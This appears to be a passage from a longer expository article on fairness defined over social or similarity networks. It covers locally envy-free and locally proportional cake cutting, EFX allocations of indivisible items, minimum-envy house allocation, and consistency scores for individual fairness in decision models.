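Everyone would rather pay $3.99 than $4.79 for the same eggs, but people dividing a piece of land may want different parts of it. Each person then judges a neighbour's share by what it would be worth to that person, not to the neighbour. The proof that everyone in a connected network must receive the same thing therefore no longer applies, and people can be content with very unequal shares.

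Tucker-Foltz (2021), in *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes*, gives an example that can be pictured as dividing a strip of land 48 metres long. Three people form a chain, so person 2 knows the other two, who don't know each other. Person 1 wants only the first 12 metres, person 3 wants only the last 12, and person 2 values every metre equally. If persons 1 and 3 get the parts they want and person 2 gets the 24 metres in between, nobody wants to swap, because persons 1 and 3 have all the land they care about and person 2 has twice as much land as either of them.

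Researchers call this kind of problem cake cutting. The cake stands for any good that can be cut at any point and whose parts people may value differently.

### Envying no neighbour, and matching their average

Let A(i) be the share that person i receives and V_i(X) the value of a piece X to her. In the model of Abebe and colleagues, the whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, the values of separate pieces add up, and a share may consist of several pieces. The shares must together make up the whole cake, since otherwise giving everybody nothing would count as fair.

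A division is locally envy-free if nobody values a neighbour's share above her own:

V_i(A(i)) ≥ V_i(A(j)) for every neighbour j of i.

It is locally proportional if everyone values her own share at least as much as the average of her neighbours' shares:

V_i(A(i)) ≥ the average of V_i(A(j)) over i's neighbours j.

Local envy-freeness implies local proportionality, because if an agent values no neighbour's share more than her own, she can't value the average of their shares more either. The converse fails, because she may envy one neighbour's excellent share even when another's poor share brings the average down to the value of her own or lower.

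If everyone knows everyone, the first condition becomes ordinary envy-freeness. The second becomes proportionality, which means that each of n people values her share at 1/n of the cake or more. If she values the whole cake at 1 and her own share at v, the other shares have an average value of (1 − v)/(n − 1) to her, which is no higher than v exactly when v is at least 1/n.

The table shows four ways to divide the strip of land, all from Tucker-Foltz.

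| Person 1's metres | Person 2's metres | Person 3's metres | Locally envy-free | Locally proportional | At least 1/3 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 12–36 | 36–48 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0–3 | 12–36 | 3–12 and 36–48 | yes | yes | no |
| 0–3 | 12–33 | 3–12 and 33–48 | no | yes | no |
| 0–4 | 4–36 | 36–48 | no | no | yes |

In the second division, person 1 gets only a quarter of the land she wants. The other three-quarters go to person 3, who has no use for them, but person 1 doesn't know person 3 and so has no one to envy. In the third, person 2 has 21 metres and envies person 3, who has 24. Person 1 has 3, which brings the average for person 2's neighbours down to 13.5. In the last division, everyone gets at least a third of the value, but person 1 gets half as much of the land she wants as her only neighbour does.

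### What happens when links disappear

Removing a link takes away a comparison and leaves the others unchanged, so a locally envy-free division stays locally envy-free. In particular, a division without any envy is locally envy-free in every network.

Removing a neighbour with a poor share can break local proportionality, because it raises the average share of those who remain. Abebe and colleagues show this with four people. Persons 2, 3 and 4 value all parts of the cake equally. Person 1 values only the first and last quarters, at 1/2 each.

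| Share of | Part of the cake | Value to person 1 | Value to persons 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 to 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Person 2 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Person 3 | 3/8 to 5/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Person 4 | 5/8 to 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If all four know one another, everyone passes. Person 1 values her own share at 1/4 and the other three shares at 1/4, 0 and 1/2, which also average 1/4. If the links between persons 1 and 3 and between persons 2 and 4 are removed, the network becomes a cycle, and person 1 knows only persons 2 and 4. She values their shares at 3/8 on average, so she now fails, even though the only share she can no longer see is one she considered worthless. Person 3 fails too, because she values her own share at 1/4 and her neighbours' shares at 5/16 on average.

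Abebe and colleagues prove that, for any two different connected networks of the same people, there are tastes for which some division is locally proportional in the first network but not in the second. Someone who aims for local proportionality therefore needs to know exactly who compares with whom. It is safe to assume too many links when the aim is local envy-freeness.

### Cut and choose in a network

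Two people can divide a cake without envy if one cuts it into two pieces that she values equally and the other chooses. Abebe and colleagues extend this method to larger groups:

1. One person, the cutter, cuts the cake into n pieces that she values equally.
2. The others line up so that anyone who can see another chooser's share stands ahead of that person.
3. In this order, each takes the piece she values most among those left.
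4. The cutter takes the last piece.

The cutter envies nobody, since she values every piece at 1/n. Nobody envies the cutter, because her piece was still available when each of the others chose. A chooser doesn't envy another chooser whose share she can see, because she chose earlier and could have taken that piece.

For example, Ann cuts a day of computing time into morning, afternoon, evening and night, which she values equally. Everyone can compare their share with Ann's. Bea can also see Cem's share, and Cem can see Dan's. Bea, Cem and Dan all like the morning best, then the afternoon, then the evening. Bea chooses first and takes the morning, Cem takes the afternoon, Dan takes the evening, and Ann is left with the night. Dan would much rather have Bea's morning, but he can't see what she got.

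The method works if, leaving out the cutter, no chain of links among the choosers leads back to where it started. Abebe and colleagues call such a network a cone of a directed acyclic graph, and the method still works if links are removed from it. A mutual link between two choosers is a cycle, so if friends all see each other's shares, every link must involve the cutter. The network must be a star, possibly with some links missing. The seven college applicants couldn't divide a cake this way, because whoever cut it, some of the other six would still be friends with one another.

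A cycle causes trouble because the cutter knows only her own tastes. Everyone in the cycle might value the first piece at 2/3, the second at 2/9, the third at 2/27 and so on, with the last piece worth whatever remains. Each piece is then worth more to them than all the later pieces together. One person in the cycle gets the best piece that anyone in it receives, and the person in the cycle who can see her share will envy her, however many worse pieces that person has. This holds for any order of choosing and any number of pieces. The cutter could avoid this envy only by giving nothing to anyone in the cycle. In a connected network with two-way links, they, or others left with nothing, might then envy a neighbour who got something.

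### The cost in total value

Even when an authority can find a division without envy between neighbours, that division may waste much of the cake's value. Abebe and colleagues add up the value that people place on their own shares, then compare the highest possible total with the highest total that a locally envy-free division can reach. The price of local envy-freeness is the largest ratio of the first total to the second, across all the tastes people might have.

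Suppose 10,000 people divide an estate. A hundred of them are specialists, who each want only one hundredth of the land, and no two want the same hundredth. The other 9,900 are generalists, who value every part of the land equally. The total value is highest, at 100, if each specialist gets the whole hundredth she wants, worth 1 to her, and the generalists get nothing.

If everyone knows everyone, a specialist can't have more land than any generalist without causing envy, and all generalists must have equal amounts. The best envy-free division gives everyone a ten-thousandth of the estate. That is worth 0.01 to each specialist, if it lies in the part she wants, and 0.0001 to each generalist, so the total is 1.99. Avoiding envy reduces the total value by about 98%.

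Even a network with few links, which rules out little envy, can limit the total just as much. Suppose the 10,000 people form a chain in which every hundredth person is a specialist. A generalist next to a specialist must have at least as much land as she does, the next generalist must have at least as much as the first, and so on until the next specialist. Each extra square metre for a specialist therefore requires another square metre for each of 99 generalists, so the total again can't exceed 1.99.

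Abebe and colleagues prove that something similar is possible in every connected network with two-way links. They choose about √n people as specialists and assign each a separate group of about √n/2 or more generalists. Each specialist must be able to reach everyone in her group by a path that passes only through generalists. They show that such groups always exist by building them from the ends of a tree that connects the whole network. Under the fairness condition, each generalist has at least as much land as her group's specialist. Since the generalists' land can't exceed the whole estate, the total value stays below a fixed number, about 5, however large the network is. Without the fairness condition it would be √n, so the price of fairness grows at least in proportion to √n.

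By the theorem, every network has some assignment of tastes for which avoiding envy between neighbours greatly reduces the total value, but the loss can depend on who has which tastes. If the hundred specialists sit side by side at one end of the chain, only one of them has a generalist as a neighbour. The other 99 can each have their whole hundredth of the estate, because no specialist wants another's land. The total is then just over 99, about 1% less than if envy were allowed. If everyone knows everyone, the same tastes lead to a 98% loss, whoever has them. Having few links can therefore greatly reduce the loss, though not in the worst case.

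The size of the loss also depends on how the model compares people. In the model, the whole estate is worth 1 to everyone, so the hundredth that a specialist wants counts for as much as the entire estate does to a generalist. Someone who doubts that comparison has less reason to worry about the loss.

Abebe and colleagues knew only a loose upper limit on the price, proportional to n. According to *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020), Bertsimas and colleagues had shown that the price of ordinary envy-freeness grows no faster than √n. An envy-free division is also locally envy-free, so the same limit applies to neighbours, and the worst-case price grows as √n in every connected network. The √n limit also applies to local proportionality, but Abebe and colleagues left open whether the price of local proportionality can be that high in every network.

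### How many questions a fair division takes

Tastes are private, so dividing the cake requires asking people about them. The standard model, named after Robertson and Webb, allows two kinds of question: how much an interval is worth to a person, and where to cut so that the piece from a given starting point has a given value to her. Cut and choose on a network takes (n² + 3n − 4)/2 such questions for n people, or 33 for seven. The counts below omit constant factors and assume honest answers.

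Ordinary proportionality needs about n log n questions for n people, but ordinary envy-freeness proved far harder. In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a method that always ends but has no limit on the number of questions. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first method with a limit, which is a tower of six n's (n to the power of n to the power of n, and so on). Even for four people, that number has too many digits to write down. Restricting envy to neighbours seemed a way to make the problem easier.

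The main difficulty is handing out the whole cake, since it is easy to hand out only part of it without envy. The usual solution relies on domination, where one person dominates another if she wouldn't envy him even if he received all the cake that is left. For example, if she values her own share at 0.4, his at 0.3 and the leftover cake at 0.08, she dominates him. Once everyone in one group dominates everyone outside it, the group's members can leave with what they have, and the others can divide the rest among themselves.

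In *Cake Cutting on Graphs*, Bei, Sun and colleagues (2019) use a weaker form of this idea to achieve local proportionality in any network. A person can leave with her current share once it would still match her neighbours' average even if they received all the leftover cake. She meets this condition if she envies nobody and dominates at least one neighbour. After she leaves, her neighbours keep receiving cake, so their lead over her grows until they can leave too.

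The hard part is getting the first person into this position. Bei and colleagues let her cut the leftover cake repeatedly, so that she comes to value her own share much more than somebody else's, though that person may not be her neighbour. People along the path between the two then swap pieces until one of her neighbours holds the piece she values so little. Cake from other rounds makes up for what anyone loses in a swap. The number of questions grows exponentially with n.

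Tucker-Foltz proves that in some networks local proportionality takes at least on the order of n² questions, which is more than ordinary proportionality needs. Suppose all the answers so far are consistent with everyone valuing every part of the cake equally. By the equality proof, everyone must then get exactly 1/n of it, so nobody has anything to spare. Now take a point where the piece of one of Ann's neighbours meets a stranger's piece. If no question to Ann has involved that point, she may value the cake just on the neighbour's side slightly more and the cake just on the stranger's side slightly less. Her earlier answers would be the same, but she would value her own share less than the average of her neighbours' shares. The method therefore has to ask her about almost every such boundary.

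If she knows a random half of a large group, the number of these boundaries is usually on the order of n, and this is true of many people in Tucker-Foltz's networks. If everyone knows everyone, there are no strangers, so only the boundaries of her own share matter.

*A Discrete and Bounded Locally Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol on Trees* (Ghalme, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for finding a locally envy-free division on any tree, a connected network without cycles. The number of questions the method puts to people grows faster than exponentially with the number of people, and a single long chain is the hardest case. Far fewer questions are needed if nobody is more than two links from some central person, as in an organisation with a director, team leaders and team members.

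In autumn 2026, new results on ordinary envy-freeness superseded most of this work. Sokolov had already reduced the tower of six n's to roughly n to the power of 8n² in 2023, and Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, lowered the limit to one that grows only slightly faster than 2ⁿ. A month later, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, used random choices to reduce the average number of questions to a power of n. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, lowered that power and proved that random choices can't bring the average below the order of n².

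In *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Aziz (2026) then bounded the number of queries by a power of n without using random choices. In each round, a cutter divides the leftover cake into pieces that she values equally. The method trims some of the pieces until it can give everyone one without envy, and the trimmings form the new leftover. Until a group can leave, each round adds at least one pair in which one person dominates another. There are at most n² such pairs, so a group can leave after at most n² rounds.

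Earlier methods could need exponentially many questions to find the right trims. Aziz starts with every possible matching of people to pieces and chooses questions so that each failed test rules out at least half of the remaining matchings. The proof checker Lean has confirmed a limit of n⁷ log n questions, and a refinement of the method lowers it to n⁶ log n.

A division without any envy meets both local conditions in every network, so the last four rows of the table apply to both.

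| What the method achieves | Network | Questions, up to constant factors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local proportionality | any | 14ⁿ | Bei and colleagues |
| Local envy-freeness | any tree | n to the power of a multiple of n | Ghalme and colleagues |
| Local envy-freeness | tree of depth two | n⁴ log n | Ghalme and colleagues |
| Local envy-freeness | star | n² | Ghalme and colleagues |
| No envy at all | any | 2ⁿ times a power of n | Ye and Bai |
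| No envy at all | any | about n³⁰ on average | Mackenzie and Suzuki |
| No envy at all | any | n¹² log n on average | Farhadi and Hajiaghayi |
| No envy at all | any | n⁶ log n | Aziz |

For a general network, comparisons therefore no longer have to be limited to neighbours to make the problem manageable. Simple networks still have an advantage, which may be larger than the table indicates. In the undated research note *A Note on Locally Fair Cake-Cutting*, Chen observes that local envy-freeness needs at least as many questions as there are links, up to a constant factor. A tree has only n − 1 links, so this bound does not rule out much faster methods on trees.

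None of these general methods is practical for people sitting round a table. For seven people, n⁶ log n is more than 200,000. The counts also exclude the calculations between questions. Carried out directly, Aziz's method requires tracking all n! ways of matching people to pieces, which is more than two billion billion for 20 people. Mackenzie and Suzuki's method needs far more questions, but it also limits the average amount of calculation to a power of n.

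## Envy between neighbours when items cannot be divided

Suppose two friends both want the last ticket to a concert. Whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. Land can be cut up in a way that leaves nobody envious, but this doesn't work for tickets, flats or jobs. Someone handing out such items can check whether the particular people, items and network links allow a division in which nobody prefers a neighbour's share. If they don't, she can accept small amounts of envy or try to keep the total as low as possible.

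### When envy can be avoided

As with a cake, the authority usually has to hand out everything. It can then be difficult even to check whether an envy-free division exists. If two people agree on what each item is worth, there is one exactly when the items can be split into two sets of equal value. Misra and Nayak (2021) point out in *On Fair Division with Binary Valuations Respecting Social Networks* that this is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem efficiently.

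Limiting who compares with whom can make a fair division possible. In an example simplified from Bredereck and colleagues, a company has four rewards for a manager and two salespeople, who all like every reward equally. Someone must get at least two rewards and someone else at most one, so someone will be envious if everyone compares with everyone. If the salespeople compare only with each other, giving the manager two rewards and each salesperson one causes no envy.

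Fewer comparisons can also make a fair division easier to find. When everyone compares with everyone, the problem is NP-hard. In a strict hierarchy it is easy, but only because the fairness requirement is so weak that the authority can meet it by finding someone whom nobody sees and giving that person everything.

In other networks, fewer comparisons make the problem harder. Suppose the items are identical gift vouchers. If everyone compares with everyone, each person must get the same number, so the authority only has to check whether the vouchers divide evenly. But suppose there are ten vouchers for three teams of 3, 4 and 6 people, and people compare themselves only with their teammates. The authority can give one voucher to each member of the two larger teams, or two to each member of the smallest team and one to each member of the team of four. If someone in the team of six can also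 see what a member of the team of four gets, the second option makes her envious, so only the first remains. With many teams and many such one-way links, it is hard to find a way to hand out all the vouchers without causing envy. Bredereck and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even if nobody compares themselves with more than two others.

The problem is easy when all links run both ways, because linked people must then get the same number of vouchers. It becomes hard again when people's tastes differ. Misra and Nayak consider people who either like or dislike each item, and they require every item to go to someone who likes it. Finding a division without envy between friends is then NP-hard, even if the friends form a single chain. Small groups are still manageable, even with thousands of items, because items that the same people like are interchangeable. With seven people, for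 example, there are at most 128 kinds of item.

Misra and Nayak find that local proportionality is NP-hard as well. They also study a variant in which a person with d neighbours must get at least 1/(d + 1) of the value she places on all the items together. This version is easy to check, since what she needs doesn't depend on what her neighbours receive, but it is often impossible to satisfy. In a chain of four people with the same tastes, the two at the ends would each need half of the total value and the two in the middle a third each, for a total of five-thirds of the value available.

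### Envy up to one item, or up to any item

A weaker standard allows envy that depends on a single item. A division is envy-free up to one item (EF1) along the links if, for every person i and every neighbour j whom she envies,

V_i(A(i)) ≥ V_i(A(j) without g) for some item g in A(j).

An allocation is envy-free up to any item (EFX) if the inequality holds for every item g in A(j), including the one i values least.

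For example, Ann has a bicycle and a lamp, and her friend Bea has a kettle. Both value the bicycle at 10, the kettle at 5 and the lamp at 1. Bea envies Ann, but wouldn't if Ann didn't have the bicycle, so the division is EF1. It isn't EFX, because Bea would still envy Ann if Ann had the bicycle but not the lamp. If Bea gets the lamp as well as the kettle, the division is EFX. She still envies Ann, but removing Ann's only item, the bicycle, would end the envy.

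EF1 divisions always exist, even when everyone compares with everyone. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, people can reach an EF1 division by taking turns to pick one item each. Someone who picks after Bea may envy Bea's first choice, but she likes each of her own picks at least as much as the one Bea makes in the next round, so she would not envy Bea if Bea's first item were removed.

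Payan, Sengupta and Viswanathan (2022) ask in *Relaxations of Envy-Freeness Over Graphs* how many items people must hide, in total, to remove all envy between neighbours. The answer depends on the smallest set of people that includes at least one person from every pair of neighbours. Everyone takes turns picking items, and the people in this set pick first in each round and hide the first item they get. Among the seven college applicants, A, B and E form such a set, so hiding three items is enough. If all seven knew one another, it could take six.

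No better guarantee is possible for a connected network. If everyone has the same tastes, there are many items, and no two bundles are worth the same, one person in every linked pair envies the other, so someone in each pair has to hide an item. With other tastes, far fewer hidden items may be enough.

EFX is much harder to achieve. Ioannis Caragiannis, one of the researchers who introduced it, calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). Payan and colleagues prove that a star network always has a division that is EFX along the links, whatever people's tastes. They use cut and choose, with the person in the centre sorting the items into n bundles, any of which she could accept under the EFX rule.

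If the centre values each bundle at the sum of its items' values, she can make the bundles by adding items from most to least valuable, each to the bundle that is worth least so far. The last item added to each bundle is then its least valuable, and no other bundle was worth less just before she added it.

The method also works if a group of people with identical tastes replaces the centre. Payan and colleagues have a separate proof for chains of four people. For longer chains they have only an algorithm, which succeeded on every case they generated from the records of Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly.

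They also found a setting where the existence of an EFX division depends on the network. The items are a mix of desirable items and chores, and each item matters more to a person than all the items less important to them combined. An EFX division may not exist if everyone compares themselves with everyone else, but one always exists if the network has two people who are at least four links apart.

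Sparse networks also help when people pick items in a fixed order, as sports teams do in a draft. Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *First In, Last Out*, assume that each person values her least favourite item at 1, the next at 2, and so on. They look for orders that guarantee EFX between neighbours whatever the rankings are. If at least five people all compare with one another, they can pick at most two items per person under such an order. The longest such order goes through everyone once and then back in reverse. In a long chain, the limit is about four and a half items per person.

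### Three people and eight items

For about ten years, nobody knew whether an EFX division always exists when everyone compares with everyone. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues proved in *EFX Need Not Exist* (April 2026) that one doesn't always exist if the value of a bundle can depend on how its items go together. For instance, a left shoe is worth little without the right one.

The example has three people, here called Ann, Bea and Cem, and eight items. The items are two each of types a, b and c, plus one x and one y. Ann's type is a, Bea's is b and Cem's is c. Ann values the pair a and y at 6, b and c at 5, and a and x at 4. She values every other pair at 3 or less and any item on its own at 1. A larger bundle is worth as much to her as the best pair in it, unless it contains b, c and x, in which case it is worth 7. The same rules apply to Bea and Cem, with their own types in place of Ann's.

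Without the special rule for three items, there would be only one EFX division, apart from versions in which people exchange roles.

| Person | Items | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a, y | 6 |
| Bea | b, c, c, x | 4 |
| Cem | a, b | 5 |

Under the special rule, Ann objects because removing one c from Bea's bundle leaves b, c and x, which are worth 7 to Ann. Akrami and colleagues show that the rule doesn't make any other division acceptable, so no EFX division exists.

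But the only objection is Ann's to Bea's bundle, so if Ann and Bea don't know each other, the division in the table is EFX along the two remaining links. The three people are interchangeable in this example, so removing either of the other links would also allow an EFX division. This agrees with Payan and colleagues' result for stars, since three people joined by two links form a star. The counterexample therefore shows that EFX can fail in a triangle of friends, but not that it fails in networks generally.

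The first version of the example came from a computer search and was hard to check by hand. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (2026) followed in May with symmetric examples that people can check by hand. EFX can fail even if extra items bring diminishing returns, as when several items provide the same feature and only the first one adds value. Akrami and colleagues extend their example to any larger group, as long as there are at least five more items than people. With three people and at most seven items, an EFX division always exists. With three people and more items, the authority could always achieve one by leaving a single item out.

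### When values add up

The counterexample does not settle the simplest case, in which a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) lists what is known for such additive values. An EFX division exists for three people, for four people with up to nine items, and for any number of people if they have at most three different sets of values between them. It also exists if every item has one of two possible values.

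In October 2026, *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) still described whether EFX allocations always exist for four or more people in general as one of the field's central open problems. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems includes *Existence of EFX Allocations*, where the task is to find a counterexample. One reason to think a counterexample may exist is that EFX can fail for chores. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) proves this for every number of people from four upwards, even when the burdens are additive.

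In the meantime, approximate versions are available. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an efficient method for any number of people with additive values. Each person values her own bundle at no less than 64.77% of anyone else's bundle with any one item removed. The best earlier guarantee for any number of people was about 61.8%. These guarantees also hold in every network.

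Even an exact EFX division may be wasteful. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* describes cases in which everyone places some value on every item, yet any EFX division could be changed so that someone gains and nobody loses. The authority would then have to decide whether limiting envy is worth leaving some people worse off than they need to be.

### Total envy when everyone gets one item

Weakening the standard in this way is no use when each person receives a single item, such as a flat. Removing a neighbour's only flat always ends the envy, so every allocation is EFX. Hosseini, Payan and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical House Allocation*, instead look for the allocation with the least total envy. If h(i) is now the flat that person i gets, her envy towards a neighbour j is

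max(0, V_i(h(j)) − V_i(h(i))),

and the total adds up everyone's envy towards each of their neighbours. If people agree on what the flats are worth, only one person in each linked pair can envy the other, so each link contributes the difference in value between the two flats.

Suppose five people form a star and the flats are worth 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. The total envy then depends only on which flat the person in the centre gets.

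| Value of the central flat | Total envy | People who envy someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 11 | 28 | 4 |

Giving the centre the median flat, worth 3, minimises total envy because the sum of the distances from a set of numbers is smallest at their median. But this allocation makes three people envious, while giving the centre the cheapest flat makes only one person envious, although that person's envy is very large. Minimising total envy therefore conflicts with minimising the number of envious people even in this small network, and the total doesn't show how the envy is distributed.

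If the five people form a chain instead, the best allocation puts the flats in order of value along it. The differences between neighbours are then 1, 1, 7 and 1, for a total of 10. No other order can have a lower total, because the differences along the chain between the cheapest flat and the most expensive one must add up to at least 10, the gap between their values. In a ring the minimum total is 20. If everyone knows everyone, the total is 56 regardless of who gets which flat.

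The inequality between the flats is the same in all these cases. Sorting them along a chain reduces envy only by ensuring that people with cheap flats aren't neighbours of people with expensive ones. As with the college's three places, minimising envy can mean giving the best items to one circle of friends.

Finding the minimum total envy is NP-hard in general, even when everyone agrees on the values. If half the flats are worth 0 and the other half are worth 1, the total envy is the number of friendships between people with good flats and people with bad ones. The office then has to split the network into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible, which is a well-known hard problem. The minimum is also hard to approximate. Hosseini and colleagues show that, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can guarantee an error much smaller than the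 largest total envy possible in any network of that size.

The problem is also hard when friends form several separate chains, although it is easy for a single chain. Suppose the flats fall into a few price groups of equal size, with large gaps between the groups. Each chain then has to fit within one group to avoid large differences between friends. The office therefore has to fill each group exactly with chains of different lengths, and no efficient method is known for doing this.

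### When people want different flats

People rarely agree on what flats are worth, but this causes little difficulty if everyone knows everyone. Each person then compares her flat with all the others, no matter who lives in them, so her envy depends only on which flat she gets. The office can therefore use a standard matching method to assign the flats with the least total envy. In a sparser network, her envy also depends on which flats her friends get, and the method no longer works.

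According to Inamdar, Jain and Pandey (2026), in *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations*, the problem is NP-hard even if nobody has more than one neighbour. They give an efficient method for such networks when people either like or dislike each flat. It works because two friends can always get two of any three flats without envy. If both like only the same one, they get the other two. The office can therefore assign flats to one pair of friends at a time, and envy can arise only in the last pair, when just two flats are left, so at most one person ends up envious. If the number of people is odd, someone has no neighbour and can take the last flat, so nobody has to be envious.

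Inamdar and colleagues also consider buildings with many identical flats. The problem is hard in general even with only two types of flat, as the example with good and bad flats shows. However, the minimum can be found efficiently if there are only a few types and the network is close to a tree. When every flat is different and the network is a tree, the number of steps their method takes grows roughly as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of people, provided the values are whole numbers of moderate size. For 20 people, 2ⁿ is about a million, whereas there are more than two billion billion ways to allocate the flats.

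All these methods have to fill every flat. If there are more flats than people, the office can also reduce envy by leaving good flats empty. *Minimizing Envy and Maximizing Happiness in Graphical House Allocation* (2025) therefore counts both the people who get a flat they like and the people who don't but have a neighbour who does. Suppose the five people in the star all like the same four flats, and there are plenty of others that nobody likes. Four people are happy and one is envious whether the good flats all go to people on the outside or one goes to the person in the centre and three to people on the outside. The office can prevent all envy only by leaving all four good flats empty, and then nobody is happy.

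## Comparing a person with the most similar cases

An office that wants to check whether it treats like cases alike needs a similarity graph, which links people whose cases are alike. A network of friends is unsuitable because friends who compare flats may have little in common except their friendship. Some tests on a similarity graph also compare each person's result with the average of her neighbours' results, but they count a better result as a fault as well as a worse one, because either way similar people got different results.

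### The consistency score

The best-known of these tests comes from *Learning Fair Representations*, a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues. It compares each person's decision with those of her k nearest neighbours, the k people whose records are most like hers. The formula in the documentation of AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, is

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |h(i) − average of h(j) over i's k nearest neighbours|,

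where the sum covers all n people. The toolkit's default is five neighbours.

For yes-or-no decisions, the difference for each person is the share of her neighbours who got the opposite decision. The seven college applicants are equally qualified, so everyone's six nearest neighbours are the other six applicants. Each accepted applicant has four rejected neighbours out of six, a difference of 2/3, and each rejected applicant has three accepted neighbours out of six, a difference of 1/2. Consistency is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43, and it would be the same whichever three applicants the college had accepted, regardless of who is friends with whom. The accepted applicants count as less consistently treated than the rejected ones only because fewer people share their result.

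*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) leaves out protected attributes such as gender when finding a person's nearest neighbours. If gender counted, men and women with the same qualifications would be further apart, and an employer who treated them differently could still appear consistent. In an example from the paper, the first ten results of a January 2017 search for a "brand strategist" on Xing, a German job portal, were five men and five women, which passed a test for gender balance. But the portal ranked one man fifth and a woman with similar scores for work experience and education thirtieth, further down the list than employers usually look.

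The consistency formula is easy to get wrong. An older page of AIF360's documentation divides by k in the wrong place, so it subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions instead of their average. If a lender accepts everyone, each person's decision is 1 and her five neighbours' decisions add up to 5. The lender's consistency then comes out as only 0.2, even though it treats everyone the same. Lahoti and colleagues mention fixing a minor bug in Zemel's formula, which was probably this one. Their version takes the difference between the person's decision and each neighbour's, then averages those differences. This gives the same result as subtracting the neighbours' average when decisions are yes or no, but the result can be very different when they are probabilities.

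With the correct formula, a lender that accepts everyone or rejects everyone gets a perfect score. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how good the decisions are, and improving one often harms the other. Lahoti and colleagues replace each person's record with a blend of typical profiles, chosen so that people who are alike apart from their protected attributes remain alike. In one comparison on German credit data, this raised consistency by 9% and lowered accuracy by 1.3%. On American data about reoffending, consistency rose by 6% and accuracy fell by 10%.

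### A penalty on each link

Another approach is to adjust a model's outputs until linked people get similar ones. Jian Kang and colleagues did this in 2020 for data that come as a network, and *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* developed the idea for models that are already in use. Suppose a model gives person i the output y(i), and the adjusted output is f(i). The method chooses the adjusted outputs that minimise

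Σ (f(i) − y(i))² + λ × Σ w(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j))²,

where the first sum covers everyone and the second covers every link. The weight w(i, j) is larger the more alike i and j are. The first part keeps the outputs close to the model's, and the second penalises differences between similar people. The number λ determines how much the penalty matters.

In the paper's example, a model decides whom to show an advertisement for a job in Python programming. It selects Charlie and Dave but not Alice, although all three know Python. Suppose the model's outputs are 1 for Charlie, 1 for Dave and 0 for Alice, every link between them has a weight of 1, and λ is 1. The adjusted outputs are then 0.75 for Charlie and Dave and 0.5 for Alice. Each person's adjusted output is the average of the model's output for that person and the adjusted outputs of the other two, so Alice's is (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3.

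The paper suggests correcting the unfairness by showing Alice the advertisement too, but the penalty doesn't favour that solution. It lowers Charlie's and Dave's outputs as well as raising Alice's, and the average stays at 2/3.

Applied directly, the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues limits how much the outputs for any two people can differ, however unlike the people are. For a thousand people, that means almost half a million limits. According to *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, adjusting the outputs to meet all these limits changes them a lot and makes them less accurate. The link penalty avoids much of this loss because it ignores pairs of people who aren't similar. But it only penalizes large differences between similar people and doesn't rule them out.

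### What one average hides

The consistency score is an average over a whole population, so it can hide the people whose treatment differs most from that of their neighbours. Madeleine Waller, Odinaldo Rodrigues and Oana Cocarascu make this criticism in *Beyond Consistency* (2025), and they are also concerned that the score depends on how one measures similarity. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) repeats both concerns but still uses the score because it is simple.

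Suppose two lenders each decide on 100 applications and compare every applicant with her five nearest neighbours. At the first lender, each applicant gets the same decision as four of her neighbours. At the second, 80 applicants get the same decision as all five, and the other 20 get the opposite decision from all five. Consistency is 0.8 at both lenders, but only the second has 20 people who could each point to five similar applicants with a different result.

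Waller and colleagues therefore start by scoring each person separately. For yes-or-no decisions, the score is the share of her neighbours who got the same decision she did. They then choose a cut-off, such as 0.5, and summarise the scores in two ways. The proportional consistency score is the share of people at or above the cut-off. In the example, it is 100% at the first lender and 80% at the second. The balanced conditioned consistency is the average of everyone's scores after replacing any score below the cut-off with 0. It is 0.8 at both lenders, so it needs to be read together with the proportional consistency score.

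Used together, the measures can reveal low consistency for some people that the average hides. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, calculated them for a model that predicts from American census data whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. With five neighbours and a cut-off of 0.5, average consistency was 0.893, the proportional score was 0.914 and the balanced score was 0.871. The 8.6% of people below the cut-off therefore contributed only 0.022 to the average, so their own scores averaged about 0.25. These people, about one in twelve, got a different prediction from three-quarters of their nearest neighbours, on average.

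### Comparing a person with a weighted average

All these scores treat the five nearest neighbours equally, even if one is almost identical to the person and another is much less like her. They also use only the final yes-or-no decision. Zhao and Ng's approach, local predictive consistency, instead compares a person's probability, or any other numerical output, with a weighted average of her neighbours' outputs.

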